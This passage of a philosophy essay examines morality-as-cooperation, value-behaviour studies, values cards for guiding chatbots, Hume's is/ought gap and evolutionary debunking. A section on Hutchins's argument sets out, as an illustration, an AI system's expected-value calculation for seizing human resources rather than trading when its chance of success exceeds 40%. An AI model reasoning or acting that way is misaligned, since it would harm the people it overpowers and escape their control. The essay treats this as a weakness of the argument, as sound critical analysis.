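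Curry and colleagues can reply that they expect priorities to vary with circumstances, which makes the theory easier to test. More people should side with Confucius where courts are weak and people depend on relatives for protection, and more with the duke where courts are reliable and people often deal with strangers. Researchers could measure these conditions independently in many societies, then put the sheep case to people there. If the prediction held, it would help explain why the two answers exist. The son would still have to decide for himself, since he could understand why his neighbours think as they do and still believe they are wrong.

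### Whether combining the types adds guidance

Combining the seven types into more specific values might supply the missing guidance. There are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible combinations, including the seven single types and 21 pairs. For each pair, supporters of the theory proposed a value that combines the two types, then looked in scholarly and popular writing for evidence that people consider it good. They found an example for all 21. The table shows six.

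| Types combined | Resulting value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Family and deference | Filial piety | Show special respect to your parents |
| Reciprocity and property | Restitution | Return things to their owners |
| Deference and fairness | Arbitration | Submit disputes to an impartial authority |
| Family and property | Primogeniture | Leave the inheritance to the first-born |
| Family and fairness | Gavelkind | Divide the inheritance equally among sons |
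| Fairness and property | Queuing | Serve people in the order they arrive |

These values give clearer instructions than the types do. A newcomer told to "join the back of the queue" knows what to do, whereas one told to "be fair" might not. But they still conflict. Filial piety gives the son a reason to protect his father, restitution a reason to give back the sheep, and arbitration a reason to let the duke judge the case. Likewise, a farmer with three sons and one farm can follow primogeniture or gavelkind but not both, and the theory gives him no reason to choose one over the other.

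Much of the added guidance also comes from outside the types. Family and property don't lead specifically to primogeniture, which some societies adopted and others did not. They could just as well combine into a rule that relatives must not steal from one another, or that a family should own its land jointly. Similarly, a son who wants to know what filial piety requires would need to consult his own tradition.

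This freedom makes the 21 successes less impressive. Although the researchers chose a candidate for each pair before looking for evidence that people value it, they could combine two types in several ways, and there are words for many values, so a suitable candidate was rarely hard to find. A fairer test would be whether another team could also find a value for every pair drawn from a rival list, such as the foundations of moral foundations theory.

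Including vices raises the number of possible values to 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186, if each type can be present as a virtue, present as a vice or absent. Mutiny, for example, combines loyalty among soldiers with disrespect for their officer. The theory gives no general way to tell whether such a mixture is good or bad. If the types can also combine in different proportions, the number of possible values is unlimited.

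Supporters argue that a system that combines the right elements would contain every possible moral value. That may make it a good way to classify values, but a system that includes every value gives no basis for choosing among them. Supporters accept that the theory doesn't predict which combinations will actually exist, and they suggest that the elements may be universal while the combinations differ between cultures. If so, people share the general elements, but most of the specific guidance comes from combinations that vary by culture.

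### Whether general values predict what people do

A value that guides someone's conduct should, it seems, also help predict it, but Van den Berg and colleagues give reasons to expect only weak predictions. Before a value can affect what a person does, she has to notice that it is at stake, judge what it requires, intend to act on that judgement, and carry out the intention. Circumstances can interfere at every step. The same value can also support opposite acts. Concern for others can lead one person to speed to get his mother to hospital and another to keep to the speed limit to avoid hitting someone.

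Earlier studies had mostly found correlations of no more than .2 to .3 between general moral values and particular kinds of behaviour, so the values explained at most 4–9% of the variation. Van den Berg and colleagues ran three further studies in the Netherlands, all based on self-reported behaviour.

| People | Values measured | Behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,320 | Care and fairness in general | Volunteering and unpaid care for others | No significant association |
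| 1,396 | Group, reciprocity, deference and fairness | Following the COVID-19 rules in spring 2020 | Values explained an extra 1.3–2.7% of the variation |
| 2,379 | Care and fairness, in general and towards animals | Eating chicken and meat substitutes | Values about animals were better predictors |

Only the second study tested morality-as-cooperation. It used the judgement statements for four of the seven types and controlled for age, gender and education. The largest association was between fairness and social distancing, at .15 on a scale where 0 means no association. People who valued their group more also followed the rules slightly more. Deference had no significant association with any of the three kinds of compliance, although the government had issued the rules and two of the three deference statements were about obeying superiors or authority.

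In the third study, eating meat substitutes had an association of .07 with general care and fairness and .23 with care and fairness towards animals. When the researchers included both measures, the association with the general values almost disappeared. But even the values about animals hardly predicted how often people ate chicken (−.07).

Unreliable measurement accounts for some of the weakness. The three statements about each cooperative type had low internal consistency, with alphas of .49 to .61. The measure of social distancing was about as unreliable as the measure of fairness, and correcting for both would raise the association from .15 to roughly .25, which is still only about 6% of the variation. The sample was also unusual, since students recruited the participants and 93% had higher education. Family was not among the four types, an unfortunate omission because during the lockdown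 it gave people reason both to visit an elderly parent and to stay away.

The third study is also weaker evidence for specific values than it looks, because the questions about animals differed from the general ones in subject as well as precision. Someone can care a great deal about fairness between people and very little about chickens. The result does show that a general value like fairness leaves out who deserves fair treatment.

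These studies also have a more basic limitation because, like factor analysis, they depend on differences between people. The more widely people share a value, the more likely the studies are to miss its influence. If everyone in a town thinks theft is wrong and so nobody steals, that belief guides the whole town, but differences in how strongly people hold it can't predict who will steal. The weak predictions are good evidence that we can learn little about particular acts from questionnaire scores, but much weaker evidence that the seven types don't influence conduct.

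### Values cards are more specific but less widely shared

Klingefjord and colleagues chose to collect much more specific values. They want a card to be precise enough to judge a chatbot's reply by, and they argue that people meaningfully share a value only if it is specific enough for others to check who holds it. By that standard, we would learn very little from finding that two nations both value family.

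Fewer people hold any specific value. The trial's 85 cards came from about 485 people, fewer than six per card on average, even though all were Americans discussing one of three questions. Many more would probably have accepted a card if they had seen it, since people can recognise a value in someone else's words. But a researcher who counted only the cards people produced would conclude that Americans share few values, when counting types might have suggested that they share nearly all of them.

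The table compares the two approaches by sorting four cards under the types. Three cards come from the trial, and the fourth, *Honest Exchange*, is one of the three honesty cards that Klingefjord and colleagues use to explain the format. The sorting is illustrative, and another reader might do it differently.

| Card | What it asks ChatGPT or the speaker to consider | Closest type | What the type leaves out |
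|---|---|---|---|
| *Religious Adherence* | Whether actions fit the user's religious beliefs | Deference | Which authority to obey, and how |
| *Honest Exchange* | Whether the listener understands and can contribute | Group or reciprocity | How to speak so that this happens |
| *Inspiring Discipline* | Role models, strategies and a sense of achievement | Heroism, as fortitude | What the discipline is for |
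| *Informed Autonomy* | The user's freedom to make an informed choice | None | Nearly everything |

The first three cards fit a type loosely, but sorting them into types removes most of what would help someone act on them. Sorting can also hide disagreement. Participants ranked *Faith-anchored personal growth*, which would have ChatGPT consider the user's own conscience, as wiser than *Religious Adherence*. Both cards would probably be sorted under deference, and that label would not show that participants had chosen between them.

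*Informed Autonomy* is the hardest card to fit into the seven types. The codebook's entry for deference includes due respect for peers, but encouraging a girl to decide for herself is close to the opposite of asking her to defer. The entry for property includes personal space, so a supporter of the theory could treat autonomy as a kind of ownership of one's own body, but this would stretch property well beyond the model of two animals disputing a territory. Curry and colleagues would more likely say that autonomy is a worthwhile goal but not a moral one. In that case, the most common card among participants who had had or considered an abortion would not describe a moral value.

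The trial may exaggerate the problem, because participants were describing good advice from a chatbot, not their own priorities. Researchers could test how well the types fit by giving all 85 cards and the codebook to coders who don't know the theory, and letting them answer "none of these". If the coders often disagreed or chose "none", the seven types would poorly describe what participants cared about. If most cards fitted, the two approaches could be describing the same values at different levels of detail. Researchers could then repeat the test with cards from other countries to see how much the values within each type differ.

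### The case for thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues argue that AI developers and public institutions need "thick models of value". They take the word "thick" partly from philosophers' work on thick concepts and partly from anthropology, where a thick description explains what an act means to the people involved. A thick model restricts the form of a value but leaves its content open, much as a grammar restricts how people build sentences but not what they talk about.

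"Full-Stack Alignment" contrasts thick models with a more common way of representing values, which is to record people's preferences. Such a record can show that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so out of ambition or under pressure from others. When two groups disagree about free speech, it shows their opposite rankings without the reasons they could discuss, such as the search for truth or the protection of human dignity. It also can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from any other change in what people prefer.

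The other common way is to write values down in ordinary text. Suppose an AI model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give her the answers, which would help her pass, refuse, which would help her learn, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three fit the word "helpful", so the instruction doesn't settle which to choose. A bare instruction to help one's family likewise doesn't tell the sheep thief's son what to do.

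Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to make a model thicker:

- restrict what counts as a value, as values cards do;
- require a connection to situations in which people actually use the value or norm;
- ask what function the value or norm serves in human life;
- require each new value to be a demonstrable improvement on an earlier one.

Morality-as-cooperation does something like the third, because it connects each type to a problem the type helps solve. This makes the theory more useful than its list of seven names. If respect for property exists to prevent fights, the son has a good reason to return the sheep before the owner notices it is gone, and less reason to start a public quarrel once it is back. Knowing the function helps him apply one type, but it doesn't help him decide what to do when property and family still conflict after he has considered the function of each.

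Values cards have a similar limit because they are also text. The format narrows the possible interpretations, but a model still has to interpret the card. Under *Religious Adherence*, ChatGPT should attend to actions that fit the user's beliefs, but it would still have to work out what those beliefs require of a frightened girl. Edelman and colleagues leave open, among other questions, whether values collected this way can reliably guide an AI agent as users would wish, and whether moral graph elicitation can work for larger and more diverse populations.

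Participants in an online discussion, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, raised other doubts. One liked the method for helping groups of people agree but expected it to contribute little to AI alignment. Another objected that the proposal focuses on connecting individuals to the companies and governments above them and neglects relations between agents at the same level. This objection is only partly fair, because Edelman and colleagues devote a section to AI agents that negotiate with one another by making commitments based on values. The same participant also asked what happens if people hold the wrong values and cannot recognise it. More detailed cards would not solve that problem, since a value can be mistaken even if it is widely shared and specific enough to act on.

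## Whether a shared moral type is one we ought to follow

Suppose people in every society approve of deference to superiors. A young woman whose father-in-law tells her to give up her job could accept that they do and still ask whether she should obey him. She can't answer that question from even a complete survey of what people approve of.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The argument "Everyone approves of deference, so you ought to defer" needs another premise, such as "you ought to do what everyone approves of", and no survey can establish that premise.

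In a chapter of his thesis on this problem, Curry identifies eight mistakes that writers call "the naturalistic fallacy" and argues that his theory commits none of them. One is to assume that whatever is natural is good. Curry's standard is the common good, and he claims only that people are naturally disposed to pursue it. He also thinks that Hume was attacking philosophers who tried to derive duties from reason alone. In Hume's view, desires supply the missing premise. For example, if you want to punish cheats, and Derek cheated, then you ought to punish Derek.

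This kind of "ought" depends on what you want. "If you want to humiliate Derek, and hiding his clothes would do it, then you ought to hide his clothes" has the same form. Curry can say that a desire is moral only if it serves the common good, which the desire to humiliate Derek does not. But someone who has both kinds of desire may want to know why they should act on the moral one. Curry thinks there is nothing left to justify, since every justification has to stop somewhere. Theologians stop at God's commands, relativists at social conventions, and followers of Hume at certain human desires. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard suggests that we can justify our values if we still endorse them after reflection. Curry replies that this is circular, because we would be using our moral sense to approve our moral sense.

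He compares goodness to sweetness. Evolution explains why people like sugar, and it would be odd to ask whether sugar is really sweet. He thinks it is just as odd to ask whether the things people find morally good are really good.

The comparison leaves the young woman's question open, because people who like sugar can still ask whether they should eat it. Curry points out that our taste for sugar, salt and fat is a bad guide now that these foods are plentiful, and that moral feelings may be out of date in the same way. Revenge may have kept order among small bands armed with sticks and stones, but it may be a terrible rule for countries with nuclear missiles. He would judge moral feelings by how well they promote cooperation, assuming we want to promote it. This helps the young woman only if she wants the cooperation her obedience would preserve. If she cares more about her job, the theory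 gives her no reason to give it up. Curry accepts that people with different values may be unable to agree on what they ought to do, even when they have the same information.

### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers argue that evolution gives us a reason to doubt our moral beliefs. The best-known version comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes. The argument runs as follows:

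1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, mainly by shaping basic tendencies that resemble those of other animals.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has none, only an extraordinary coincidence could have led us to the truth, so most of our value judgements are probably wrong.
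4. If it has some, the realist's natural explanation is that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise truths about value. But there is a simpler explanation. Creatures that felt drawn to feed their young left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.
5. So realists have to accept either widespread error or a poor scientific explanation.

Her examples overlap with Curry's list. They include helping family members, putting one's own children before strangers and returning good treatment. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and women might not hold it against them.

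Realists might answer that people can correct such tendencies by thinking about them. Street replies that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, together with the facts. If evolution distorted all our value judgements, we would be checking one distorted judgement against another.

She thinks truths about value depend on our attitudes. On this view, there are no independent truths for evolution to have led us away from, so she doesn't conclude that morality is an illusion. The philosopher Richard Joyce draws a more sceptical conclusion from a similar argument. He argues that if evolution would have made us believe in moral obligations whether or not there were any, our belief in them is no reason to think they exist.

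Realists have defended both options that Street gives them. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can safely take one of Street's options if a particular claim about value is true and the other if it is false, so evolution gives them nothing new to worry about.

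Curry isn't a realist in Street's sense, because he thinks that values exist only in people's minds. A cooperative origin might even vindicate some moral beliefs. If "good" means "helps people cooperate", then people whose ancestors survived by cooperating should recognise what is good fairly reliably. But this argument depends on that definition, and someone who thinks "good" means something else could accept the whole evolutionary history and deny that it vindicates any moral beliefs.

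The debunking argument is strongest against the idea that the seven types must be right because everyone accepts them. Agreement among 60 societies is strong evidence if each reached its view independently. But if people in all 60 approve of favouring relatives because they inherited the same disposition, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to 60. That disposition would have spread even if strangers matter just as much as relatives.

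### Cooperation against outsiders

A conquering army can display all seven types. Its soldiers are brave, obey their officers and stay loyal to their comrades. They repay those who saved their lives, divide the plunder fairly, leave one another's shares alone and send money home to their families. A caste system can draw on the same values when families marry within their caste, lower castes defer to higher ones and everyone respects inherited property.

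Supporters of morality-as-cooperation can object that conquest and caste obstruct some larger form of cooperation, but this doesn't rule out every conquest if cooperation is measured by total benefit. Suppose 1,000 conquerors gain 2 units each by enslaving 200 people, who lose 5 units each. The conquerors gain 2,000 units and their victims lose 1,000, so anyone using that measure would have to approve.

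Supporters could instead require that everyone gains. Whether the enslaved people gain depends on what we compare their situation with. They are worse off than if the conquerors had stayed at home, but they may be better off than if they had died resisting. The model behind deference uses the second comparison, since the weaker stag gains only by avoiding a fight. To condemn the conquest, a supporter has to add a claim that isn't in the model, that the conquerors had no right to threaten a fight.

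Curry suggests that competition between groups may have inclined people towards xenophobia and aggression, and opportunities for trade and alliance towards tolerance and mutual aid, but he leaves this for future research. If he is right, opponents of a war of conquest can appeal to feelings as natural as those of its supporters. They would still need some other reason to prefer one set of feelings to the other.

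### Moral progress beyond the group

Many people now think that someone's moral standing shouldn't depend on whether they are useful or dangerous to others. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell give four kinds of evidence for this: laws against cruelty to animals, the rejection of racial and sexual discrimination, the spread of human rights, and support for people who can neither contribute to cooperation nor threaten it. For example, withdrawing support from some severely disabled people might make a country more productive, but that isn't widely accepted as a good reason to do it.

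Buchanan and Powell argue that natural selection can't explain these changes. Early human groups depended on animals for meat, skins and labour, so giving animals moral standing would have put a group at a serious disadvantage. A group that respected the rights of weaker neighbours would have given up the chance to exploit them. Buchanan and Powell are mainly arguing against conservatives who infer from our evolutionary past that people can't extend their moral concern much further.

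The philosopher Philip Kitcher replies in defence of cooperation. As Buchanan and Powell read him, he argues that moral progress consists of bringing more people into arrangements that benefit everyone, and that this has become prudent because modern technology makes it easier for poor and oppressed people to retaliate. He also suggests that domestic animals have joined an enlarged cooperative society. Buchanan and Powell answer that people still profit from exploiting animals, which can't retaliate. They add that the costs of global inequality fall mostly on the poor, who often can't cause rich countries enough trouble to make them change their behaviour.

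A second reply is that empathy, which evolved for companions people could see, now misfires when television shows them suffering strangers. But Buchanan and Powell point out that most victims of the Rwandan genocide died within arm's reach of their killers, and many of the killers were their neighbours. Buchanan and Powell give more credit to institutions and customs that lead people to treat strangers well even when they feel little empathy for them.

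These gains may not last. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, describe hostility to outsiders as a flexible response to signs of threat that people detect while growing up. In their book, they call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that can erode if harsh conditions return.

If abolishing slavery and protecting disabled people really were progress, then benefit to those who cooperate can't be the only standard of right and wrong. Buchanan and Powell give good evidence that many people have changed their minds, but they need a value judgement of their own to call the change progress. A view's popularity doesn't prove its opponents wrong, whether they are people who reject human rights or anarchists who reject deference.

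### Sloan's attempt to settle moral disputes

Mark Sloan believes that the theory can help people settle disputes about moral norms even if it can't tell them what they ought to do. He posted extracts from a draft paper on a philosophy forum under the name Mark S (2025), in *How Morality as Cooperation Can Help Resolve Moral Disputes*. He sorts conduct into three categories:

- "Descriptively moral" conduct solves cooperation problems within a group but may exploit outsiders.
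- "Universally moral" conduct solves cooperation problems without exploiting anyone.
- "Immoral" conduct creates cooperation problems.

Sloan had gone further than Curry in an earlier post, *What if cultural moral norms track cooperation strategies?* (2023), where he proposed that cooperation explains all past and present moral norms, including those that few societies share. In the draft, he argues that the norms "homosexuality is evil" and "abortion is wrong from the moment of conception" originated in the exploitation of outsiders. He hopes learning this will help groups decide whether to enforce them. He expects his principles to appeal to people because cooperation brings material benefits, feels good and suits our moral sense, but he doesn't say that anyone has a duty to adopt them.

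The categories overlap. A rule that slaves must obey their masters is descriptively moral because it helps the masters cooperate, but it is also immoral because it creates a cooperation problem with the slaves. Sloan clearly prefers the universal category, but a slaveholder who profits from the rule could accept Sloan's whole analysis and keep the rule. If the only reason to adopt the principles is that they serve people's own goals, Sloan has no further argument to offer the slaveholder.

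The analysis also can't settle who counts as exploited. Opponents of abortion think it wrongs the fetus, while their critics think a ban wrongs the woman. One reader on the forum asked Sloan what principle he applies to beings that can't cooperate, such as fetuses and animals. That is the main point in dispute, and the history of the norm doesn't resolve it. A norm can have a shameful origin and still be good. For instance, a city might introduce strict hygiene rules to drive out immigrants' restaurants, and the rules could still prevent food poisoning.

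Sloan also answers Street by arguing that morality ultimately comes from the mathematics of cooperation, which evolution merely encoded in us. This mathematics would be the same if humans had evolved like lions. But it also shows that a population of constant cheats can be stable, so a strategy's mathematical basis doesn't show that anyone should follow it.

### Whether any intelligent agents would reach the same rules

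DeLesley Hutchins made a more ambitious argument in 2024. Hutchins thinks that any intelligent agents with something to gain from cooperating, including AI systems, would work out similar moral rules for themselves:

1. The agents have different goals, but they can all benefit from trade and from protection against attack.
2. Each agent begins by judging other agents' actions by how they affect its own goals.
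3. It turns these judgements into simple rules that other agents can understand.
4. It asks what would happen if everyone followed each rule, a test that Hutchins adapts from Kant, and keeps the rules that would help agents in general.
5. The agents negotiate over their remaining differences and punish those who break the rules.

Hutchins expects the result to include freedom to pursue one's own goals, honesty, and bans on harm and theft. AI systems with goals as different as making paperclips, earning profit and protecting wildlife could all accept such rules. Researchers could use simulations to test which rules survive.

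The fourth step is the weakest, because an agent can see that a ban on theft would benefit everyone and still steal when it expects to get away with it. Punishment solves this problem only if the other agents are strong enough to punish the thief.

Hutchins recognises that unequal power could therefore undermine the whole argument. Among humans, a few people acting together can overpower even the strongest individual, but small countries can't do this to a superpower, and people might not be able to do it to an advanced AI system. Suppose an AI system can gain 10 units by trading with people. It could instead try to seize their resources, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 50 if it fails. A selfish system does better by trading if the attempt's chance of success is below 40%, and by attacking if the chance is higher.

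Trade also becomes less valuable to AI systems if people have little to offer them. Hutchins compares this to the European settlement of the Americas, where the settlers had much more power than indigenous people and little interest in trading with them. Hutchins says the argument could also fail if a single AI system had no rivals to cooperate with, if AI systems cooperated only with one another, or if they lacked the empathy that restrains most people when they could gain by cheating.

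The last difficulty is deciding whose interests count. Hutchins would like the moral community to be as large as possible, but admits having no argument for this from first principles. The argument for common rules gives agents of roughly equal power a reason to adopt them. It doesn't show that a much more powerful agent ought to spare a weaker one, which is the case where people would most need such an argument.

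### What a vote for "wiser" can justify

Participants in moral graph elicitation judge whether one value improves on another, which is closer to the young woman's question than asking what people approve of. But the finding that most participants judged a value wiser is still a fact about what people think. It justifies following the value only if their judgement is reliable or they have the right to decide.

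In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that under some conditions the majority of a jury is more reliable than its individual members. The American trial had at most about 15 judgements per arrow. If 15 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 79% of the time, but if a common prejudice reduces each person's chance to 40%, that falls to 21%. The participants' judgements also weren't fully independent, because they all relied on stories written by the same language model.

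In Taylor's account, moral growth doesn't depend on how many people agree. Pete would have grown by giving up his assumption about eldest children even if his whole town disagreed. Taylor claims only that the new view improves on the old one, which can be true even if everybody shares an error.

Slaveholders making a moral graph in 1800 might judge it wiser to look after slaves' health than to frighten them into working, and wiser still to teach them to read. Each step could be an improvement, although all three values presuppose slavery. A developer who used the highest-ranked card would get a model that advises people on how to be kinder slaveholders. Street's point about reflection applies here, because the slaveholders would be testing each value against others that contain the same error.

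If the enslaved people took part, their accounts could show the slaveholders a mistake they would recognise once they saw it, and the procedure would be fairer. Residents of a town can have good reason to accept a fair vote on a speed limit even if they think the majority chose the wrong speed. Similarly, a fair vote could entitle a company to use a value in a chatbot shared by millions of people, but it wouldn't oblige those who voted against the value to live by it. The American trial would not give a company even this limited authority over users in other countries.
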